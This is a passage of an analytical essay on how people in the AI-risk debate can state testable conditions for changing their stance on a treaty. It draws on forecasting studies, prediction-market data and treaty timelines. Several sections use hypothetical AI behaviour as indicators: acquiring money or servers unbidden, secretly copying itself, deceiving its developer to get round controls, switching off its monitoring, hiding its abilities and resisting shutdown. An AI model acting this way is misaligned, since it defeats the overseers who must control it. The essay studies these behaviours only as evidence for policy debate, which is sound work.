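| Nothing: "AI shows dangerous autonomy" | Nearly everything, since a self-driving car that hits a cyclist might count |
| Event: an AI system obtains money or computing power that no person told it to obtain | Whether a laboratory test counts, or ten dollars of cloud credit |
| Threshold: it happens outside any test designed to provoke it, and people spend over $5 million stopping the system and repairing the damage | Whether the condition has failed or the event is merely late |
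| Date: before 1 January 2029 | Whose account of the cost to believe |
| Source: a court judgment, an official investigation or the developer's own published account, appearing by 1 July 2029 | What the sceptic has to do about it |
| Stance: the sceptic will publicly support a treaty that caps the size of training runs | Whether staff wages count towards the $5 million |

The threshold matters most here because it replaces a disputed adjective with a cost that can be calculated. It comes from one of the forecasting questions that McCaslin and colleagues drew from their interviews. For that question to resolve "yes", developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it has done something such as hacking or acquiring significant resources. McCaslin and colleagues also wrote a measurable question about the fear that AI will take power away from ordinary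 people. One way for it to resolve "yes" is for AI systems to prevent at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Naming a source also limits the condition to reported incidents, so one that a company successfully hushes up won't count. Metaculus's question checklist includes deciding whether a question is about the "true answer" or what a particular source publishes. A sceptic who wants the true answer should list fallback sources. One who accepts the narrower version should admit that a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing happened.

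### Who can give the verdict

A condition is observable if someone outside both camps can tell whether it has been met from information open to them. This depends mostly on the source of the verdict. The five common sources are the public record, an outside evaluator, a company's private data, expert opinion and the speaker's own judgment.

**The public record** includes statutes, court judgments and published accident reports. Betting markets provide some evidence that relying on it causes the fewest disputes. Mahrous (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, examined 529,408 Polymarket contracts and found that traders had formally challenged the outcome of 1,634, or 0.31%. The rate was 0.08% for contracts that settled from an automatic price feed, 0.15% for those that relied on a sports official, and 1.01% for those with no identifiable source. It reached 1.64% for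 contracts on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a keyword, even though anyone could read the evidence. These are only associations, and a contract about a football score is easier to write than one about a war. But they fit a warning from Metaculus against questions that depend on someone saying particular words. A person under pressure to make a statement tends to choose softer words. "I'll change my mind when the head of an AI company admits it's out of control" has this weakness.

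**An outside evaluator** can see things that never reach the public record, but only if a company gives it access. Anyone who had named the UK AI Security Institute as judge in the summer of 2026 would have had trouble relying on it by the autumn. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not be able to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

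Private evaluators were also gaining access in the same months. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors for a first phase of evaluations inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but judges that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as an employee. Anthropic had made that pledge first. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Evaluators with access still have to produce something that outsiders can use, which is the problem named in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

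A government evaluator may have access to a model but lack independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the American testing centre, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has also declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. So a condition that relies on an evaluator currently needs two extra clauses, one requiring the evaluator to publish its verdict and another stating what happens if it never gets the model.

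**A company's private data** would settle whether many of the most interesting conditions have been met, such as those about how often a model gets round its monitors in ordinary use. Reporting laws have begun to change who sees such data. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

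Those reports go to officials, though, and the public can't look them up. The California act exempts them from public-records requests but provides for anonymised summaries from 2027. A sceptic could tie a condition to the summaries if they turn out to be detailed enough. Otherwise, outsiders must rely on what a company chooses to say about itself. This is the "institutional faith" that the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes to replace with verifiable evidence.

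Expert opinion is observable when the author says which experts, what question they will answer and how large a majority is enough. "When most experts agree" leaves all three open, and each camp already has its own list of experts.

**The speaker's own judgment** decides whether any condition of the form "I'll know it when I see it" has been met. The speaker may be sincere, but an outsider can only wait to be told. The speaker can partly fix this by saying publicly which past incidents would have counted. A reader could then at least predict the next judgment.

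### When the precise version misses the point

The main objection to both standards is that they push people towards whatever is easy to measure. Tetlock (2015) grants much of this in *Edge Master Class 2015*. Policymakers care about the stability of the eurozone, he says, but a tournament can only include questions about something like Spanish bond yields, which reveal little about it. He calls this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. One of Metaculus's model questions shows how much relevance can be lost. The site rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as ambiguous and suggests forecasting the country's score in the 2050 *Freedom in the World* report. Two strangers would agree on the score, but a country can lose many points without collapsing, and the 2050 score would not show when a collapse had happened.

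The rewritten condition about autonomy has a similar flaw. Suppose a firm tells an AI agent to finish a large calculation by Friday. The agent rents thousands of extra servers without being asked to, and the firm spends $6 million on the bill and the clean-up. This satisfies every clause, even though the agent was only doing its job badly. But the condition would miss a model that secretly copied itself elsewhere if nobody noticed, because nobody would spend money trying to stop it. The guide *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among the ways AI forecasting questions fail, and the server bill is a fair example of both. Such cases weaken the likelihood ratio, as a careless judge does, by adding false alarms that are about as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one.

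Psychologists discuss this problem as one of construct validity, which is how well a measurement captures the property it is supposed to stand for. An IQ test lacks construct validity if it mostly measures practice at IQ tests rather than intelligence. AI benchmarks raise the same doubt. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives a sample question about whether AI will be "strong at software engineering" by 2030, defined as scoring above 70% on APPS, a collection of programming exercises with automatic tests. In its illustration, the chance that the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if the answer is "yes" and 10% if it is "no".

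The score is public and the threshold is exact. But the exercises are short and self-contained, while software engineers spend much of their time on large programs whose requirements keep changing. Some of the solutions might also have been in the model's training data. If it passed 70% for that reason, the question would resolve "yes", but nobody should raise their forecast of world growth to 45%. Someone writing a condition can check for this fault by imagining the dullest way it could come true and asking whether they would still change their mind.

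Measurements also get worse once people have a reason to influence them, a tendency known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. If a treaty depended on the $5 million figure, a developer that opposed the treaty would record the repairs as routine maintenance, and a campaigner for it would include everyone's overtime. A developer can also train a model on exercises that resemble a benchmark. A worse risk is that someone causes harm in order to win, and Metaculus discourages questions that would create that motive.

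A vague phrase like "dangerous autonomy" doesn't capture the feared property either, because each reader can decide what it means, and they will disagree again when something happens. But the objection does show that one precise indicator is seldom enough, and there are three reasonable ways to strengthen it.

The most common approach is to use several indicators. Tetlock suggests clusters of small questions that each bear a little on a large one. To find out whether China is becoming more aggressive, one could ask about naval clashes, fishing rights and defence spending. Karger and colleagues add that the indicators should correlate strongly with the outcome and weakly with one another. A cluster is harder to game than a single number, and a single fluke can't decide the result. Margaret Levi, a political scientist at the master class, objected that a string of aggressive acts might not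 add up to an aggressive country. Tetlock agreed, and claimed only that the answers would strengthen one side of the debate. That is enough for a change of belief, but for a change of stance the author also has to say in advance how many of the indicators it would take.

Using a named panel makes a question somewhat less rigorous but more relevant, since people can often recognise what they can't define. Tetlock credits Drazen Prelec of MIT with the idea of asking forecasters whether a panel of Russia experts would judge, at the end of 2016, that Russia had become more aggressive than the year before. The question then needs no definition of "aggressive" beyond the panel's view. McCaslin and colleagues combine the two methods in a question about whether aligned AI of human-like generality will exist by 2070, which depends partly on test scores and partly on surveys of experts. The main weakness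 of a panel is that its judgment depends on who sits on it. If each camp picks half the members and both camps agree on the question beforehand, neither can easily disown the result, though the members may still share a mistake.

The third repair is a rule for borderline cases, which any threshold will produce. An AI that kept 4.9% of adults from voting would fall just short of McCaslin and colleagues' figure, but few people would be reassured by that. The author could say that wages count towards the $5 million, and that a named arbiter will decide any case where the total is between $4 million and $6 million. The parties to the cultured-meat bet also needed an arbiter, and would have done better to choose one in 2016.

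In the betting data, Mahrous found that contracts with any clause for edge cases had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. Among contracts with such clauses, however, fuller coverage was associated with a quarter of the odds. He suspects that people write these clauses when they already expect trouble. If so, a single token clause is a sign of a risky contract, and the sensible response is to write more clauses.

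Ambiguity is hard to spot by rereading one's own text. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave language models the rules of Polymarket contracts and found that they could not reliably predict which ones people would dispute. Once a dispute had begun, models with web access agreed with the final ruling 89.58% of the time. Real events expose ambiguities that nobody saw in the wording. An author can find some of these early by giving a few strangers or models the condition and reports of past incidents, then checking whether their verdicts match.

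### How to mark a condition

Each standard gets one of three marks. The mark for specific wording depends on the observation, the threshold, the date and the resulting stance, while the judge counts toward the mark for independent observation.

| Mark | Specific wording | Independent observation |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Two strangers with a full record would agree on all four parts | An outsider can reach the verdict from published information, or a named evaluator or panel has undertaken to publish one |
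| Partly met | They would agree on what kind of event counts, but the threshold, date or resulting stance is missing or unclear | The verdict depends on an evaluator without assured access or a duty to publish, on data that a company must report only to officials, or on experts whom the author hasn't named |
| Not met | They would disagree about what kind of event counts | Only the author can give the verdict, or only a company that is free to stay silent |

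On this scale, "AI shows dangerous autonomy" fails both standards, and the full rewritten version meets both, despite the server bill. The marks measure whether people could tell that a condition had come true, so a condition can score well and still be a poor guide to danger. A condition can also meet only one of the standards. "A model at this company will switch off its own monitoring before 2028, and I'll then back a treaty" is specific, but outsiders can't check it if the company is allowed to keep its logs private. If a real statement can be read two ways, it gets the mark for the more generous reading, because people seldom word interview answers as carefully as contracts.

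## The last two standards: resolution in time and equal treatment of both camps

The rewritten condition about dangerous autonomy resolves by 1 July 2029. If it resolves yes, the sceptic will back a treaty and diplomats can start negotiating one. Whether that helps depends on how long the negotiations take and what AI can do by the time they finish.

### The timing test

A condition resolves in time if

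date of resolution + time needed to act < date when the harm becomes irreversible

The date of resolution is the day the verdict becomes public, which may be months after the event. The time needed to act covers negotiation, ratification and the arrival of inspectors. The date when the harm becomes irreversible is the hardest to estimate, because it can pass before anyone notices the harm. An AI that had secretly copied itself to thousands of computers might be impossible to remove long before it hurt anybody.

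If a condition resolves at the start of 2030, and negotiating an AI treaty then takes as long as negotiating START, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons, the treaty would be ready to sign in 2039. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, mentions START's "nine years of intermittent negotiation". START took three more years to come into force, so 2042 is a more realistic date for an AI treaty to take effect. The draft would then give governments 120 days to find their large clusters of AI chips and move them to declared sites.

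The newest published dates for very advanced AI are much earlier. In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The term means, roughly, AI good enough at research that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

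Neither milestone is a point of no return, since a company could reach both and stay in control. But Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such a system, so the start of 2028 is a reasonable proxy for the date advocates are worried about. Sceptics have later dates in mind. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) jointly with three forecasters from the *AI 2027* team. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years, which suggests 2075 or later.

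The table combines these dates with three speeds of negotiation. SALT I, an earlier nuclear agreement, took two and a half years. The six months in the last row is an invented figure for a treaty that governments had drafted beforehand.

| Time needed to act | Treaty ready if the condition resolves at the start of 2030 | Latest useful resolution if the harm is irreversible from 2028 | From 2035 | From 2075 |
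|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine years (START) | 2039 | 2019 | 2026 | 2066 |
| Two and a half years (SALT I) | Mid-2032 | Mid-2025 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2072 |
| Six months (treaty already drafted) | Mid-2030 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2034 | Mid-2074 |

The condition fails at every speed on the earliest date but passes easily on the latest. At START's pace, the earliest date would have required it to resolve in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2. So the two camps can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about whether a condition resolves in time. A condition is meant to be useful to people who disagree with its author, so it should also pass on the other camp's dates, or the author should say which date they are relying on.

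Delay also raises the probability of catastrophe needed to justify a treaty, as doubts about compliance do. If a limit does 5 units of harm and a catastrophe does 100, and six in ten dangerous futures pass the point of no return before the treaty is ready, the reversal threshold rises from 5% to 12.5%. A forecaster who moves from 1% to 6% would have changed sides at the old threshold but doesn't at the new one. Someone can therefore say for years that it is too early to tell, then consistently conclude that it is too late for a treaty to be worthwhile.

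Any margin for error has to be generous, because forecasts change. Between the publication of *AI 2027* in April 2025 and the joint essay later that year, Eli Lifland's median for AI that matches top humans at nearly everything moved from 2031 to 2035. Then his team's forecasts began to shorten. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought it probably was, based on estimates from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

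Other forecasters have mostly expected slower AI progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitics, had underestimated it most. An author can allow for such surprises by naming a calendar date and a milestone, and promising to review the question at whichever comes first.

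Diplomacy on AI has begun, though hardly on a treaty. At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. For comparison, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, six years before the SALT talks opened. At Shenzhen in November, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial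 intelligence". Negotiators would then need another word for what a treaty would ban.

### Waiting to see the harm

"I'll believe it when it happens" is a reasonable response to many risks. If an AI adviser gives bad tax advice, people can sue and the company can fix it. Dean Ball prefers to let courts deal with harms as they appear, which works for any harm a court can put right.

Waiting to see who was right doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to act on the answer. Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence too. People who think superintelligence will kill everyone and people who think it won't both expected humanity to survive 2026, since nobody had built it, so survival has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Some less dramatic conditions can also be met too late. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view of AI will have failed if AI matching top humans is in use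 within a decade. That is a real concession, but if *AI 2027* is right about what such AI does next, there would be almost no time left to act.

An early indicator has to appear well before the harm and be more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one. It is easy to find measurements that do only one of these. The joint essay accepts that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so high scores could hardly show which camp was right. Three of its writers had spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and found none. They ended by calling for metrics that would tell the two futures apart "before we get there". *AI 2027* has since brought its dates forward sharply, so the next two years should now separate the two views better than expected in 2025.

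One candidate is coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the AI Futures Project published in August, gives Kokotajlo's median estimates: uplift was 2, the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and a company could do without human programmers at an uplift of about 20. Growing the amount above 1 from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. If the trend held, an uplift of 5 would give 11 months' warning. An uplift of 1.1, which programmers might not notice, would still give only a little over three years, far less than the nine years START took.

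Outsiders would struggle to use this indicator, too. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4, twice Kokotajlo's estimate, while an earlier METR study had measured between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR itself thought too low. A condition set at 3 might already have been met or be far from being met, depending on which estimate is used. Uplift also measures how fast AI is improving, while the dispute is largely about whether people will keep control of it. The indicator would need to be paired with another, such as a published test in which a leading model hides its abilities from its developer or resists being switched off.

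Early evidence tends to be weaker than late evidence, which suggests asking for different responses at different times. A sceptic could promise to support preparations, such as drafting a text and building equipment to inspect chips, after a modest warning sign, and to support the limit itself only after a stronger one. The preparations would be easy to abandon and would shorten the time needed to act. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* acknowledges that governments may prefer smaller steps that keep a later shutdown possible, and says that a team at MIRI is working on them. It recommends against this approach because its authors are "not confident the situation will get much clearer before it's too late".

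### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open while studying whether to build on wild land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately the French economist Claude Henry, showed that standard cost-benefit analysis is biased towards building when a decision can't be undone and the future is uncertain. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher criticised studies that treated random outcomes as certain.

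Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. A society can develop a valley now or leave it alone and decide again later, when it will know what the valley is worth. Development is permanent. Write B(built) and B(wild) for the later benefits of each choice, and E for an average over everything that might turn out to be true. A planner who waits and learns can expect later benefits of

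E[max{B(built), B(wild)}]

because they will pick whichever is better once they know. A planner who ignores the chance to learn counts only

max{E[B(built)], E[B(wild)]}

The first amount is never smaller than the second, and the difference between them is the option value. Fisher adds that the option has value only because the planner learns by waiting.

Suppose, in the same units as before, that advanced AI brings benefits worth 5 and has a 4% chance of causing a loss of 100. Building it is worth 5 − 4 = 1 on average, so a planner with no chance to learn would build. If a pause would reveal for certain whether AI is safe, the planner could build it only in the safe case, which is worth 0.96 × 5 = 4.8. The difference, 3.8, is the option value, and a pause is worthwhile as long as the loss from delay is smaller than that. If the pause has only an even chance of producing an answer, the option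 value falls to 1.9, and if it has no chance, the option value is zero and only the loss from delay remains.

Advocates like this argument, but it also works for sceptics. Suppose the danger is 6% and a ban would never end. Building has an expected value of −1, so a planner who had to choose today would ban it. But if the planner could wait, learn the truth and ban AI only if it were dangerous, waiting would be worth 0.94 × 5 = 4.7. Waiting stops being worthwhile only when the chance of catastrophe during the wait exceeds 4.7%. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) makes the general point that cost-benefit analysis can mislead when governments can delay a policy and some effects are irreversible. A power station can't recover the money it spends on scrubbers, which is a reason to delay requiring them, but a lake that dies in the meantime may not recover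 either. The OECD likewise notes that both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be irreversible.

So anyone who appeals to the value of waiting should explain what they expect to learn and how. Advocates need a research programme that could show, during a halt, that superintelligence was safe. Ball, who argues against a ban, doubts that any programme could. Sceptics who want to wait before regulating need to name what they are waiting for, which is what a mind-change condition does. Anyone who calls for patience without such a condition cannot claim the option value of waiting.

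David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described the practical difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology easily but can't foresee why they would need to. By the time they can see the need, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s that thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge concluded that people should favour decisions that are easy to correct.

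The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes a related "evidence dilemma". AI is improving quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Collingridge worried mainly that technology gets harder to change with time. The report adds that bad regulation also becomes harder to change, which is the sceptics' main complaint about a treaty.

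### Could anyone undo a ban?

Arms treaties have often ended. START expired in 2009, and the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after thirty years. The US Senate never ratified SALT II. Moratoriums on research and technology have a more mixed record. Biologists lifted their 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments within about a year. They had called from the start for a conference to decide what should follow. Germany's government suspended operations at its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, then decided to close all its reactors, and the last shut down in 2023. Bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. Judging from these cases, a published end date helps but doesn't bind anyone.

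Critics of an indefinite pause worry more about the powers needed to enforce it than about the ban itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* gives them some reason to worry. It would require international monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The new agency's director-general, acting alone, could change the limits on training for thirty days if inaction posed a security risk, and a simple majority of the agency's council could then keep the change. A specific exemption, say for medical technology, would need a two-thirds majority, so tightening the limits would be easier than making exceptions. If computing power keeps getting cheaper, the agency would also have to monitor more and smaller machines to prevent the same training run.

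Advocates can reply that extinction is permanent, while people have overthrown many bad governments. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats the two harms as equal by definition, but a weaker one to Ball's version of the worry, in which only governments or a cartel have advanced AI and could use it to stay in power.

Someone who takes both dangers seriously can compare them directly. Suppose that five more years without a limit carry a 1% chance of losing control of AI for good, a harm of 100, and that a limit carries a 4% chance of permanent tyranny, a harm of 50. The expected harm is 1 without the limit and 2 with it, so that person should oppose the limit. If a better treaty cut the chance of tyranny to 1%, the expected harm from the limit would fall to 0.5 and they should support it, even though nothing about AI had changed. Sceptics who worry about tyranny could name a clause as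 their entry condition, such as one that ends the treaty after five years unless national parliaments renew it.

The timing test also applies to exit conditions, though delay does a different harm there. An advocate who would lift the ban "once we know it's safe" has given no date, and the agency would gain staff and allies in the meantime. An advocate who would reconsider only if the agency became a dictatorship makes the same mistake as the sceptic who waits for extinction, because both conditions would be met too late for anyone to act on them.

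### The same questions for both camps

Equal treatment means that each camp answers the questions it puts to the other: what it would need to see, by when and on whose word, what it would do then, and how likely it thinks that is. A quick way to check a demand is to swap the feared outcomes and see whether the person making it would still think it fair. A sceptic who wants proof that AI will escape control before any government restricts it would have to accept an advocate's demand for proof that a treaty will become tyrannical before anyone may object to it, and few sceptics would. Likewise, an advocate who dismisses good test results as faked must let a sceptic dismiss escape attempts as role-play.

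Some sceptics object that the demand for dated predictions favours people who expect sudden change. These sceptics can still answer the question about likelihood, which catches people who only appear to comply, most often by promising to change sides if something happens that they are sure won't.

The minimum probability that counts as a real chance has to vary from person to person, because a person's present belief limits how likely they can think a reversal is. A reasonable rule of thumb is to require a tenth of that limit. With a threshold of 5%, the minimum is 2% for a sceptic who starts at 1% and about 8% for an advocate who starts at 25%. An event with a one in ten thousand chance is too unlikely for either.

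The rule is hard on people with extreme views, such as Ball and Max Tegmark, whose limits at the same threshold would be about 0.2% and 10%. Both would do better to name conditions about other premises, such as whether a treaty could be made safe from abuse or would work.

### Why thresholds can differ

Asking both camps the same questions doesn't mean requiring the same amount of evidence from each. A criminal court convicts only when guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities. American federal courts use largely the same rules of evidence in both kinds of case, but they require stronger proof in criminal cases because they consider it worse to imprison an innocent person than to free a guilty one. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally,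 that means convicting only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

In the AI dispute, one error is to impose a limit when AI would have been safe, and the other is to impose none when it is dangerous. If the false alarm costs F and the missed danger costs M, a person should support a limit when

P(H) × M > (1 − P(H)) × F

which gives a threshold of F / (F + M). Someone who thinks a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 5%, and someone who thinks the errors are equally bad has one of 50%. If both put the danger at 10%, the first already supports a treaty and the second needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. They disagree about values, and neither is cheating.

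One person may also need different amounts of evidence to enter a treaty and to leave it, because changing course does some harm itself. If a limit does 5 units of harm, a catastrophe does 100 and any switch does 2, it makes sense to impose the limit when the chance of catastrophe is above 7%, lift it when the chance is below 3%, and otherwise keep the current policy. An advocate can therefore reasonably ask for more evidence to lift a ban than they would have needed to decide against imposing it. They should say how much more, because otherwise they could keep raising the requirement as new evidence came in.

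Someone who changes the rules for what counts as evidence is applying a double standard. For example, a sceptic might trust a company's tests when they show that a model is useful but dismiss the same company's report that the model tried to disable its monitoring. Two reports from one source may deserve different treatment. A company's admission that its product misbehaved is more credible than its assurance that the product is safe, because the company has an interest in denying the fault. But that is a reason to give more weight to the report this sceptic dismisses.

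### Who has to prove what

Each camp argues that the other should bear the burden of proof. Advocates compare AI with medicine, where a company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it. Sceptics start from a presumption in favour of liberty, under which anyone who wants to forbid something has to show that it does harm. Both principles are respectable, but they conflict here partly because the camps describe the present differently. Sceptics see the status quo as a world in which companies may build what they like, and a treaty as the change, while advocates see it as a world without superintelligence, which the companies are about to end.

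A burden of proof determines what happens while the evidence is inadequate, but people still need to say what evidence would be adequate. A drug regulator that puts the burden on companies also tells them what kind of trial would satisfy it, so a company can run that trial and win approval. Advocates who want the same arrangement for AI need to describe an equivalent test. The phrase "broad scientific consensus" in the Future of Life Institute's statement is a start, but it doesn't specify which scientists or how large a majority. Sceptics who would limit AI only on "strong evidence" of danger likewise need to say what evidence would count as strong.

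*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* would reverse the legal burden of proof. Any AI development that breaks the treaty's limits without the agency's authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended, which would often be impossible. The draft provides for advance authorisation and for settling disputes between governments, but the clause gives an accused developer no way to rebut the assumption. By the swap test, anyone who supports this presumption should be ready to consider a matching presumption against the agency, under which any use of its powers outside its published rules counts as an abuse unless the agency shows otherwise.

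People also say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is true of a claim that starts at one in a million, which needs a huge likelihood ratio to become believable, but someone must first give a reason for starting that low. Sceptics find it extraordinary that a computer program might kill everyone, while advocates find it extraordinary that people would keep control, at the first attempt, of something that outthinks them all. Neither side's surprise is evidence, and both sides still need to name a condition that would change their minds.

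### How to mark timing and equal treatment

In the table, the harm for an entry condition is uncontrolled AI, and the dates to check are the ones advocates give. The harm for an exit condition is a regime that nobody can dismantle, and the dates to check are the ones sceptics give.

| Mark | Resolution in time | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The verdict would leave enough time for the action the author names, even on the other camp's dates | The author answers the questions they put to the other camp, and names something to which they give a real chance |
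| Partly met | The observation could come before the harm, but it has no date, leaves too little time to act, or is in time only on the author's own dates | The author names a condition but gives it almost no chance, doesn't indicate how likely it is, or demands more of the other camp without explaining why |
| Not met | The observation is the harm itself, or could come only after it | The author asks the other camp for a condition and offers none, or treats every possible result as support |

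The autonomy condition partly meets both standards. An AI that costs $5 million to stop would be a warning short of catastrophe, but if Lifland and colleagues' dates are right, a verdict in July 2029 would come too late, even with a treaty already drafted. The sceptic also hasn't said how likely the event is. They could improve the timing by moving the deadline to early 2027 and promising to back an immediate pause on the largest training runs while governments negotiate. To meet the standard of equal treatment, they would need to give the event at least a 2% chance (if they start at 1% with a threshold of 5%) and answer any other questions they put to advocates.

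## Interviews and forecasts that measure what would move people

The $5 million in the autonomy condition came from a question that McCaslin and colleagues wrote after asking experts what would change their estimates of AI risk. Their question is much easier to satisfy than the invented condition, because in its full wording the $5 million is what the AI cost to develop rather than what people spent on stopping it. They did the study for the Forecasting Research Institute between May 2022 and October 2023 and published it in August 2024. It is the fullest attempt so far to collect such conditions and measure how informative each one is. The researchers did not ask whether anyone would change sides on a treaty, but their figures allow a rough answer.

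### From an hour's conversation to a forecasting question

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the study defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The interviewer then asked for an event that the person thought at least 10% likely to happen by 2030 and that would raise their estimate a lot. After some brainstorming, the person chose the best candidate and said what their new estimate would be if it happened. They did the same for 2050 and 2070, or for earlier dates if they expected AI to move faster. The institute promised $1,000 to anyone whose answer led to one of the most valuable questions.

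Most answers were too vague to forecast, so a team of writers turned them into questions with resolution criteria. The writers looked for ways a question could resolve "yes" or "no" for the wrong reason, and shifted the threshold if one answer seemed nearly certain. The researchers count 75 questions, including about fifteen whose wording they never finished.

Some of the meaning was lost when experts' ideas became written questions. One expert had imagined an AI disaster that pushed the United States, China, Israel and others into close cooperation on AI safety. The written question leaves out the disaster and asks whether, by 2050, an international organisation with a budget of at least $20 million will be checking that its members follow a set of AI standards. The United States and China must both belong, and alignment experts must agree that its leaders understand the risk of extinction.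 This is one of the few questions in the set that come close to describing a treaty, but it uses the treaty only as evidence of how much danger remains. The question did not reach the final survey.

Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question to narrow the list. They then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, estimating how likely the event was and how high they would put the extinction risk if it happened. Eleven experts answered a shorter survey of three or six questions each, so each question got only four to six expert answers.

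### How much the answers would tell people

For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, such as whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess. Among questions due to resolve by about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in forty). For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but the answers varied so much that this could easily be chance.

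The popular questions were an easy comparison to beat, since nobody had chosen them as evidence about extinction. The chess question scored 0.00% of the maximum value of information. The near-term interview questions averaged about 1.2%. The best question of any date scored 6.3%, so a superforecaster who learned its answer could expect to keep almost 94% of their uncertainty.

The table gives the results for seven questions. "Multiplier" is how many times higher a person's estimated probability of extinction would be if the event happened, averaged over the group. "Share" is the question's value of information as a percentage of the maximum.

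| Question | Superforecasters: multiplier | Share | Experts: multiplier | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel or other basics (2030) | 13.4 | 3.6% | 1.9 | 1.3% |
| Scientists judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap (2030) | 1.9 | 1.4% | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| AI matches graduate students in a two-hour exam (2040) | 1.0 | 0.1% | 1.4 | 4.2% |
| Developers shut down an AI that seeks power (2050) | 2.4 | 1.6% | 1.4 | 3.0% |
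| AI kills over a million people and the response fails (2050) | 23.2 | 6.3% | Not asked | Not asked |
| High spending on AI, alignment hard, politicians inattentive (2070) | 1.3 | 0.5% | 4.2 | 10.2% |
| No aligned general AI exists (2070) | 0.8 | 0.4% | 1.5 | 14.7% |

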